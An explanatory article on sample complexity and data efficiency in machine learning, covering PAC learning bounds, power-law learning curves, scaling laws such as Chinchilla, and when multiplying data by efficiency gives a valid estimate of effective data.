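# Sample complexity and data efficiency in machine-learning progress, and the limits of multiplying samples by efficiency

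## What samples, sample complexity and sample efficiency are

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of training samples it needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated problem. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is a relative measure. A method that needs half as many samples as another for the same result is twice as sample-efficient. Sample complexity is a term from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies learning mathematically, and has exact definitions and theorems there. Engineers and forecasters more often talk about sample efficiency, usually less precisely.

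Many arguments about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) involve the difference between having more data and learning more from it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He suspects that recent models improved mainly because companies widened and improved the training data, and that these models learn little more from each piece of data than earlier ones did. Forecasters often multiply the amount of data by the efficiency of learning from it, so that ten times the data, used twice as efficiently, counts as twenty times the data. Whether this is legitimate depends on what counts as a sample and what efficiency is measured against.

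### The vocabulary of training

A sample is one unit of training experience, and the unit varies with the kind of training. For a program that sorts photographs, it is a labelled example, which is a picture with the right answer attached. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, it is usually a token, which is a word or part of a word. For a system that learns by trial and error, it is one attempt at a task.

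A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the error of these predictions, so lower is better. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text outside the training set. A loss of 3.75 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 43 for the correct token, and a loss of 3.17 to about 1 in 24. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed. According to Dwarkesh's rough figures, the largest current models have around 5 trillion parameters and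 train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A model may produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts for a single task, and each rollout can be thousands of tokens long, so a single count of "samples" across pretraining and reinforcement learning mixes different units.

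In-context learning is when a trained model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, given a few sentences with their translations into an invented language, it may translate the next one correctly. This ability depends on what the model learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining, so counting only the examples in the prompt makes the model look far more sample-efficient than it is.

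Even "number of tokens" is ambiguous. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the number of unique tokens, U, from the number of passes over them (epochs), N_E, and writes the total number of training tokens as D = U × N_E. If a model trains on 100 million unique tokens for ten epochs, U is 100 million and D is one billion. Older formulas did not need this distinction because fresh text was plentiful. Two datasets with the same number of tokens may also differ a great deal in redundancy, quality and relevance to the task, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

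### Sample complexity in the PAC framework

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning precisely enough to prove theorems about it. In the version that textbooks now use, an unknown rule sorts objects into two classes. The learner receives correctly labelled objects drawn at random from a probability distribution, which it does not know and which may be anything at all. It then outputs a hypothesis, its guess at the rule. The definition allows some error, because rare cases may never turn up among the examples, and some chance of failure, because the learner may have bad luck with the draw. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future objects from the same distribution. This is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

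Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions, and someone wants to draw a handful whose types make up at least 99 per cent of the urn. His bound on the number of draws is 2h(S + ln h), with h = 100 for 1 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence. For ten types that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. If the number of types had no limit, no fixed number of draws would always be enough. Learning in general has the same problem, so some restriction on the possibilities has to come from outside the data.

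The best-known bound makes the restriction a finite list. Let H be a set of |H| hypotheses that contains the true rule, and let the learner pick any hypothesis in H that fits all its examples. Then

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples suffice. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits this form to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. The proof is short. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| hypotheses are bad, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). Set that equal to δ and solve for m.

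For a worked case, take a panel of 20 switches and a lamp. The lamp is lit when an odd number of certain switches are up, and the learner has to find out which switches count. There are 2^20 possible sets of switches, a little over a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01,

m ≥ 20 × (13.86 + 4.61) ≈ 369.4,

so 370 examples are enough. A million candidates cost only a few hundred examples because the size of the list enters through its logarithm: doubling the list adds about 14 examples. Halving the permitted error is much dearer and doubles the whole bill. Servedio's way of putting the general point is that the samples needed are proportional to the length of the description that picks out one rule from the list.

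The formula gives the number of examples needed but not the amount of computation. Finding a hypothesis that fits all the examples may require searching the entire list, which is easy for a million entries and infeasible for 2^1000. A quick algebraic method exists for the lamp, but nobody has one for many other classes of rules. Data and compute were thus already separate requirements in this setting decades before anyone trained a large language model.

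### Why these bounds do not predict the behaviour of large networks

For a neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, the list has 2^16,000,000 entries, and the same formula with the same ε and δ gives a bound of about 220 million labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs, has 60,000 images in total, and networks with far more than a million parameters classify it well. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that 220 million examples are enough but doesn't establish whether far fewer would be.

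The bound is loose partly because the distribution "may be anything at all". For the lamp, 370 examples have to be enough for every possible distribution of switch settings. If the settings are uniformly random, 27 examples identify the right set with better than 99 per cent probability, because each example has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong set. Real images and text are a particular kind of data, so a bound that must also hold for the worst possible data will be loose for them.

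*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made it hard to believe that training only ever reaches a small part of the list, which would keep the effective |H| modest. In its experiment, ordinary image networks fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly both with the true labels and with random labels, where there is nothing to learn, so whatever restricts these networks does not stop them from fitting noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theory makes a simple class of hypotheses necessary for a *guarantee* over all distributions, but that a complicated class can still succeed on the distributions that happen to suit it.

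Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory has not failed here, pointing to older bounds that weight hypotheses instead of counting them. One assigns each hypothesis h a weight P(h) in advance, giving more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). A huge set of hypotheses then doesn't loosen the bound, as long as the network that training finds has a short description. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) makes this work for language models with billions of parameters. Its method encodes a model through its training process, and at equal loss the larger models needed fewer bits than the smaller ones. When the data stay fixed, its bounds also improve with model size, as the real test losses do, whereas bounds that count hypotheses get worse.

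That is an advance, but it can't be used to predict how many tokens a new model will need, because measuring the code length requires training the model, at about 2.3 times the usual compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that how short a description is depends on the language used to write it. Wilson's bound still holds, because it applies to any weighting fixed in advance, but the theorem doesn't explain why real networks have short descriptions. In practice, researchers instead train on datasets of several sizes and plot performance against the amount of data, which gives a learning curve.

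### Sample efficiency as a ratio

Sample efficiency can be measured from learning curves. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's data efficiency relative to a reference method. The new method is trained on D tokens, and the reference method's learning curve shows how many tokens, D′, the reference would need to reach the same loss. D′ is the effective data, and D′/D is the new method's data efficiency. This ratio is the reference method's sample complexity divided by the new method's, at the same loss.

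Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit compute. Their baseline was a standard recipe with the number of epochs and parameters tuned. They compared it with a regularized recipe, which penalizes large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, and a joint recipe, which also averages the predictions of many separately trained models. They then used some of the same ideas to train an existing model further on mathematical text.

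| Method | Reference | Target | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized recipe, extrapolated to unlimited model size | Standard recipe | Loss on web text | 2.29× |
| Joint recipe, extrapolated to unlimited size and number of models | Standard recipe | Loss on web text | 5.17× |
| Joint recipe, same extrapolation | Regularized recipe | Loss on web text | Over 2× |
| Five models that the team actually trained | Standard recipe | Loss on web text | 3.75× |
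| Eight averaged models, further training on mathematics | Default recipe for that training | Accuracy on mathematics tests | 17.5× |

All of these figures come from one paper. "Five times more data-efficient" and "twice as data-efficient" describe the same joint recipe compared with different references. The 17.5 has a different task, target and starting point, so it would make no sense to average it with the rest. A sample efficiency figure tells the reader little without its reference method, task and target.

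All of these gains took extra computation. The regularized recipe made 16 passes over the text with a 300-million-parameter model, and the joint recipe trains several models where the reference trains one. Compute efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs for a given performance, can fall while sample efficiency rises, and the reverse also happens.

### The product rule

The habit of multiplying data by efficiency deserves a name; call it the product rule. In words, capability depends on the number of samples multiplied by the efficiency with which the system uses them. In symbols,

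capability = f(n × e),

where n is the number of samples, e is sample efficiency relative to some reference method (for which e = 1), and f is the reference method's learning curve. A method with e = 3 and 10 billion tokens should match the reference method with 30 billion. The rule is an informal way of reasoning, and nobody in particular seems to have proposed it.

The product rule resembles an established measure, "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's 2020 analysis *AI and Efficiency* defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. By 2019 researchers could match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, with 44 times less compute. OpenAI treated such gains and better hardware as multiplicative, and likened compute in different years to dollars that need adjusting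 for inflation. It listed sample efficiency as a separate measure, important where data are scarce. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later brought effective data, effective parameters and effective compute together in one scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size and data. This scaling law is about as close as the formal literature comes to the product rule, but data are only one of its inputs.

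The rule is true by definition at the point where someone measures e, because e is whatever number makes n × e equal the effective data. It becomes an empirical claim when a forecaster applies the same e to another dataset size, model or task, and there is reason for caution in doing so. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the equivalent multiplier for compute depends heavily on scale. Algorithmic gains might be only 20-fold at small budgets, while at 2023 budgets a single change of architecture accounts for an extrapolated 352-fold gain. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report that the value of a repeated or paraphrased token varies with the size of the model and with how much such text it has already been trained on.

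### Data efficiency in a production function

The most direct published treatment of the product rule's form comes from research on AI governance. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) studied how the AI industry would change if systems needed less data. They used a production function, a formula from economics that relates inputs to output, to describe how performance depends on data, compute and algorithms. They analyzed the data part and left aside the cost of compute. Performance with d units of data is f(d), and they assume that more data always helps but that beyond some point each further unit helps less.

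They then give three ways in which a gain in data efficiency could change the curve:

- f(d + c): the gain is like a fixed gift of extra data. This suits transfer learning, where training on one problem helps with another, and training on simulated data.
- f(a × d), with a > 1: each unit of data becomes worth a units. Better sensors might do this, or active learning, in which the system trains on examples selected for being informative.
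- f(g(d)), with g(d) > d: a general form that has the other two as special cases.

The product rule is f(a × d) with e in place of a. The additive form is a serious alternative. If pretraining is worth a fixed 10,000 labelled examples on some new task, then someone with 100 examples of their own effectively has 10,100, a multiplier of 101, while someone with a million has a multiplier of only 1.01. A forecaster who measured e in the first case and applied it to the second would overestimate the effective number of examples by a factor of 100.

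All three forms produce what Tucker and colleagues call an access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less data and so comes within reach of more people, and a performance effect, in which the same data yield better performance. They argue that the access effect would only partly erode the lead of data-rich firms, because a large firm can spread an improvement over more customers, and small gains near perfect performance can be worth a lot. For example, a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time completes 999. They also warn that a smaller dataset will contain fewer unusual cases, so a system trained on it may be more fragile in use than its test scores suggest, a difference that the product n × e does not capture.

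Their argument needs a correction, because greater efficiency in the multiplicative form can either raise or lower the value of one more unit of data. They hold that the additive form lowers this value and that the multiplicative form raises it, by the chain rule. The chain rule gives a × f′(a × d), but diminishing returns make f′(a × d) smaller than f′(d), so the product need not exceed f′(d). If performance grows with the square root of data, quadrupling efficiency doubles the value of the next sample. If it grows with the logarithm, the value does not change, and on a curve that flattens towards a ceiling it can fall. Whether better learning makes people want more data or less therefore depends on the shape of f.

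## When data and efficiency can be multiplied

For a single target, the product rule holds by definition. It helps a forecaster only if e stays the same when the amount of data, the target and the task change, and experiments can refute that assumption.

When loss is plotted against data on a logarithmic data axis, equal horizontal distances stand for equal ratios of data. If e is constant, say always 3, the new method's curve is therefore the reference curve shifted sideways by the same distance everywhere. This holds for a curve of any shape, but the arithmetic is easy for one shape that many measured learning curves have.

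### The power law

The usual formula for a learning curve is

L = E + B/D^β,

where L is the loss and D is the number of samples. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The rest, B/D^β, is the reducible loss: B sets its size, and the exponent β sets how fast it falls as data grow. With both axes logarithmic, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −β. The formula takes the model to be large enough for its size not to matter; a fuller version has a second term for size.

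Now suppose a better method divides B by k and changes nothing else. Its reducible loss is

(B/k)/D^β = B/(k^(1/β) × D)^β,

because raising k^(1/β) to the power β gives back k. The new method with D samples therefore has the same loss as the reference method with k^(1/β) × D samples. D does not appear in the factor, so e = k^(1/β) at every dataset size, and the product rule is exact.

A modest reduction in loss can be worth a lot of data. A method that cuts reducible loss by 20 per cent has k = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and with β = 0.28 it is worth 1.25^(1/0.28), or about 2.2 times the data. The 0.28 is the exponent published in 2022 for Chinchilla, a family of language models from the company DeepMind. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that a later refit of the same results gave 0.37, which would make the same cut worth only 1.8 times the data. The estimate of e therefore depends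 on the fitted exponent as well as the measured losses.

The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling n × e multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−β), which is 0.82 when β = 0.28. Each doubling therefore removes about 18 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, and halving it takes about 12 times the effective data. Ten times the data, used twice as efficiently, counts as 20 times the data but leaves 43 per cent of the reducible loss. Capability depends on the product but is not proportional to it, so a 20-fold rise in effective data does not mean a 20-fold rise in capability.

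### How the factor can drift

The derivation changed only B, but a new method could also change β. Suppose β is 0.28 for the reference method and 0.35 for the new one, with equal B and no floor. Setting B/D′^0.28 equal to B/D^0.35 gives D′ = D^1.25, so e = D′/D = D^0.25. Then e rises 5.6-fold, from about 178 at a billion samples to 1,000 at a trillion. If the methods had different values of B, e would be a constant times D^0.25, which would change both values of e but not the 5.6-fold rise.

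The product rule fails even more badly when the methods have different floors. Suppose both methods have the same β and B, but the reference method has a floor of 2.0 and the new method has a floor of 1.9. While the loss is far above both floors, the difference hardly matters. As more data brings the new method's loss close to 2.0, the reference method needs enormous amounts of data to match it. Once the new method's loss falls below 2.0, the reference method can't match it with any amount of data, so the effective data is infinite and the product rule no longer applies.

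Some of the floor comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no method removes, but flawed training data can add to the floor. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes earlier formulas for treating degraded data only as a smaller effective sample and keeping the floor the same whatever the quality. If bad labels or garbled text raise the floor, no reduction in the effective number of samples will describe the harm at every scale.

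Curves can also cross, so a method may need less data than another at one scale and more at a different scale. In the example with two exponents, if the method with the steeper slope has a B four times as large, it is worse below about 400 million samples and better above that. The table gives e for each case. The reference method has β = 0.28, a floor of 2.0 and a reducible loss of 1.0 at a billion samples.

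| What the new method changes | e at 100 million samples | e at 1 billion | e at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less reducible loss | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.35, same B | 100 | 178 | 1,000 |
| Floor lower by 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 67 |
| β = 0.35, B four times as large | 0.7 | 1.3 | 7.1 |

A researcher who tested the last method at 100 million samples would drop it.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on a raw pool of web pages with models trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset. With a large enough model and enough training, the raw pool overtakes the filtered text. Some of the crossing points are extrapolated from fitted power laws, and for the smallest models, with 80 million parameters, some fits predict no crossing. A data-efficiency gain measured for the filter on a short run with a small model would become a loss on a long run with a large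 one.

### Shift or slope: the early experiments

It takes experiments to determine whether better methods shift the learning curve or change its slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was the first study to examine this across many fields at once. The team at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, shuffled each training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For every piece they searched for the model size that did best, and they scored all the models for a task on the same held-out data. The work took about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

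| Task and measure | Methods | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word, loss | Two kinds of recurrent network | 0.066 for both |
| Predicting the next character, loss | Two optimizers, SGD and Adam | 0.094 and 0.095 |
| Speech recognition, character errors | Two network designs | 0.299 for both |
| Translation, word-piece errors | One network design | 0.128 |
| Photographs, first guess wrong | ResNets, a family of image networks | 0.309 |
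| Photographs, first five guesses wrong | The same ResNets | 0.488 |

The exponent varied widely between tasks but hardly at all between methods. Changing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) from SGD to Adam lowered the loss by about 5 per cent at every dataset size. With an exponent near 0.095, that is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models lower the curve without changing its slope, which is the condition under which the product rule holds.

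The two rows for photographs cover the same models and images, but their exponents differ because the error measures differ. A 20 per cent cut in first-guess errors is equivalent to about 2.1 times the data, and the same cut in five-guess errors to about 1.6 times. Converting an improvement into effective data therefore requires the exponent for the measure used for the improvement.

The power law also held only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image networks did no better than guessing, so the number of images made no difference and effective data had no clear meaning. At the other end, small models ran out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Using a model that has stopped improving as the reference greatly exaggerates a better model's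 data efficiency.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the matching slopes. First, Hestness and colleagues fitted these curves without subtracting a floor, which flattens them. If half the loss is reducible, a true β of 0.28 looks like 0.14. Their 0.066 and Chinchilla's 0.28 therefore measure different quantities, and a floor can also hide differences in β. Second, all their language models were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, rather than transformers, the design behind today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later found that the compute advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the most common recurrent design, grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. It found a roughly constant advantage for Adam over SGD, as Hestness and colleagues had.

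Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed the exponent, but they suggested that changing the data might. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) did this by pruning, or discarding part of a dataset before training. They began with a case simple enough to solve mathematically, in which a "teacher" perceptron labels random points and a "student" perceptron learns from them. A perceptron is a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With randomly chosen points, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to their number.

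Pruning involves briefly training a probe student, ranking the points by their distance from its boundary, and keeping only the fraction closest to the boundary, which are the hardest points. If that fraction is fixed, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the old exponent. If the fraction shrinks as the original pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of points kept. Shrinking the fraction helps because most new points in a large random sample are redundant. They lie far from the boundary, and the student already classifies them correctly. Making the selection stricter as the pool grows keeps the information from each new point roughly constant.

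The theory also predicts that when data is scarce, a student does better on the easiest examples, which show it roughly where the boundary lies, and keeping the hardest is worse than choosing at random. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, error fell faster than a power law as they started with larger pools and discarded a larger share of each. In one test, an image model pretrained on other photographs did as well after further training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

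The gain depends on the quality of the ranking, however. In the theory, if the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent, and below the limit the power law returns. Most of the ten rankings that the team tried on ImageNet did poorly, and the best let them discard only about 20 per cent of the images without hurting performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one generally fail when they keep 30 per cent or less, which is the range where the power law was supposed to break.

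The product rule also depends on whether n counts the examples in the original pool or only those kept after pruning. The exponential improvement is in the examples kept, and keeping a smaller fraction requires a larger pool. Pruning therefore helps a developer who is short of compute and needs to train on fewer examples, but it is no gain in efficiency for one who is running out of text and is limited by the size of the pool.

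### Slopes that do change

The clearest recent case of a method changing the data exponent comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. When a molecule is rotated, the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an "equivariant" network has it built into its structure. They compared an unconstrained network with three that build in symmetry to different degrees. The data exponent was 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75 for the other three, and the floors were close to zero for all four.

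These differences in slope are far too large to be noise. Between exponents of 0.31 and 0.75, e grows about 26-fold for every tenfold increase in data, so no single efficiency figure could describe the better design. But the fit covers only one tenfold range, from 10 to 100 per cent of the training set, and nobody should extrapolate the 26-fold rise over many more. The team also trained the ordinary network with a penalty for breaking symmetry, which raised the data exponent slightly but left the compute exponent unchanged.

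*Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports a similar effect from depth alone. Its networks plan routes, and the error is the gap between their route and the best one. Increasing the number of layers from 6 to 42 at constant width raised the data exponent from 0.47 to 0.71, while a wide network with 6 layers reached only 0.55. In both fields, changing the architecture raised the data exponent, an effect Hestness and colleagues had not seen with any architecture.

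### Language models since 2025

For language models, the evidence suggests that the gain is closer to a constant factor, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues, whose recipes for scarce data gave gains of 2.29 and 5.17 times, repeated the comparison at four dataset sizes from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law to each recipe. The exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so they expect the gains to persist with more data. When the exponents and floors are equal, e is the ratio of the reference method's B to the new method's B, with the whole ratio raised to the power 1/β (the paper prints the ratio upside down).

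That is weak evidence for a long extrapolation. Each curve has three free parameters fitted to only four points, and most of those points are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The small spread in the floors could also matter, because a gap of 0.07 changes e only modestly at a billion tokens but could change it many times over at a trillion, as the floor example in the table above suggests.

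Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, use a scaling law that is close to the product rule. Its data term is B/(D × ρ_D)^β, where ρ_D is an optimizer's data efficiency relative to AdamW, the standard optimizer. They made over 250 training runs with five optimizers, on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On one family of models and its dataset, ρ_D was 2.08 for the optimizer Muon and 2.57 for the optimizer SOAP. On a second family with a different dataset, the figures were 1.41 and 1.75. A forecaster who applied Muon's factor from the first setting to the second would overestimate the effective data by almost half, even at the same scale. Volkova and colleagues restrict the factors to the range of sizes they fitted.

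The more basic difficulty is that their law assumes a common exponent and floor, so fitting it cannot show whether the slopes differ. When they fitted each optimizer separately, the exponents were 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, with floors of 2.11 and 1.90. Taken at face value, these fits give Muon a flatter slope and a lower floor, so no constant factor relates the two curves. But the separate fits were unstable. Leaving out a single run could change B several-fold, with the exponent shifting to compensate, while the predicted losses stayed almost the same. The shared law also extrapolated better. When fitted to models below a billion parameters, it predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of the separate fits. This supports using a constant factor for short extrapolations, but it doesn't show that the slopes are equal.

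Liu and Gore offer a theoretical reason for expecting equal slopes. A language model's last step, called softmax, turns its internal scores into probabilities. As the right answers become nearly certain, the signal that drives learning fades, and loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time for almost any data. When every training step uses fresh text, data grows in step with training time, so the data exponent is also 1/3. This value lies between the two estimates for Chinchilla. Fits that left the exponent free gave 0.31 to 0.37 over training time for four models from another family, Pythia. If Liu and Gore are right, better methods can change only B, and cutting B by 20 per cent would always be worth as much as having 1.25³, or 1.95, times the data.

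Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a competing theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the data exponent from how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. With no adjustable numbers, their predictions closely matched the results of small language models trained on two collections of text. Liu and Gore put the exponents from this approach at 0.14 to 0.19, well below their own 1/3, and suggest that the lower values describe early training and the higher one later training. If the curve does steepen in this way, it is not a single power law. The product rule could still hold, since it requires only a sideways shift of the curve, but the conversion k^(1/β) could not, because there would be no single β to put in it.

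On both accounts the method has little influence on the slope, but neither shows that the slope cannot be changed. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds that different optimizers in a one-layer model take different paths to the same best exponent of 1/3. In that model, the slope is steeper when fewer examples lie near the boundary between answers. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, find that the optimizer does change the slope in a simplified regression problem, with an exponent of 0.31 for one optimizer and 0.12 for another. But these exponents are for model size, and they leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

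A related result for compute shows that an experiment can easily miss a change of slope if the training settings aren't tuned for each model. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) copied part of a language model partway through training to make it deeper. Combined with a small change to the connections between the model's blocks, this saved a factor of 1.30 in compute at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20. Building a deeper model from the start saved a constant factor of 1.08. The change to the connections alone also improved the slope, but the improvement vanished when the team reused the standard model's training settings instead of tuning new ones. These slopes are with respect to compute, which combines data with model size, so they don't establish that the data exponent changed.

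The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested a version of its model in which the exponents could improve over the years, and found that such improvement contributed almost nothing. But small differences in exponents are hard to detect and still matter over large increases in data. If the reference method has an exponent of 0.28 and the new one 0.30, e rises by only 18 per cent over a tenfold increase in data but nearly doubles over a ten-thousandfold increase. Volkova and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.08 for their separately fitted data exponents, all larger than the 0.02 difference in this example.

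## Model size, compute and repeated data

The learning curves above assumed a model large enough for its size not to matter. In practice developers choose the size, and their choice changes how much data they need. The usual formula that includes it is the Chinchilla law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and α are fitted constants like B and β. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The floor and the data term are the same as before. The new term, A/N^α, is the loss that comes from having a finite model, which even perfect training would not remove.

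The law addressed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. At the time, most laboratories favoured large models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which took the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

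The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the law. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

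Under this law, larger models need fewer tokens because the loss is a sum. A larger model's finite size adds less to the loss, so limited data can add more without changing the total. For a model of fixed size, A/N^α adds to the floor. Models of different sizes therefore have different floors, and e does not stay constant between them. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 10 billion parameters is 2.1 times as data-efficient as one with 1 billion when the larger model trains on 2 billion tokens, and 9 times as efficient when it trains on 20 billion. At 200 billion tokens, it reaches a loss that the smaller model could not match with any amount of text.

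### How much data an infinitely large model would save

The law also gives a limit to what size alone can do. Start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its compute. Making it 1 per cent larger and its dataset 1 per cent smaller leaves the compute unchanged. The size term then falls by α per cent of itself and the data term rises by β per cent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel, so

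α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

and the size term equals β/α times the data term. The reducible loss is therefore (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears, and cut the data to D′ so that the loss stays the same. The data term has to make up the whole reducible loss:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the saving is 8.5-fold, and the unrounded ones give the same figure. The refit gives 7.1. Most of the saving comes early, while the compute bill keeps growing, as the refitted constants show:

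| Parameters multiplied by | Data divided by | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| No limit | 7.1 | No limit |

Dwarkesh puts this limit at roughly ten and uses it to argue that larger models cannot match the sample efficiency of people, which he takes to be thousands to millions of times higher. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, around 20 times as many as the largest current models have parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the refitted law gives a brain-sized model a fourfold saving.

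His arithmetic is right, but he also says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true for the constants people have measured, but not for all the constants the formula allows. If both exponents were 0.05, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

He also relies on the law's assumption that size and data contribute to the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 training runs from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 of their own. The assumption failed where models were very large or very small for their data. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would predict. They replaced the sum with (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, in which the contributions are independent only if k = 1, and found k between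 0.31 and 0.45. This reduced the errors in predicting larger runs, by at least half in most of their tests. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own measurements k was much closer to 1, so the strength of the interaction varies between sets of runs.

The derivation of the limit also works for the new formula, because equal loss still requires an equal sum inside the brackets. The next table applies the derivation to each set of fitted exponents. One set comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted runs on another collection of web text.

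| Fit | α | β | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1× |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, independent terms | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14× |
| The same runs, interacting terms | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7× |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, independent terms | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1× |
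| The same runs, interacting terms | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7× |

So the premise is doubtful, but correcting it makes the limit lower and Dwarkesh's conclusion stronger.

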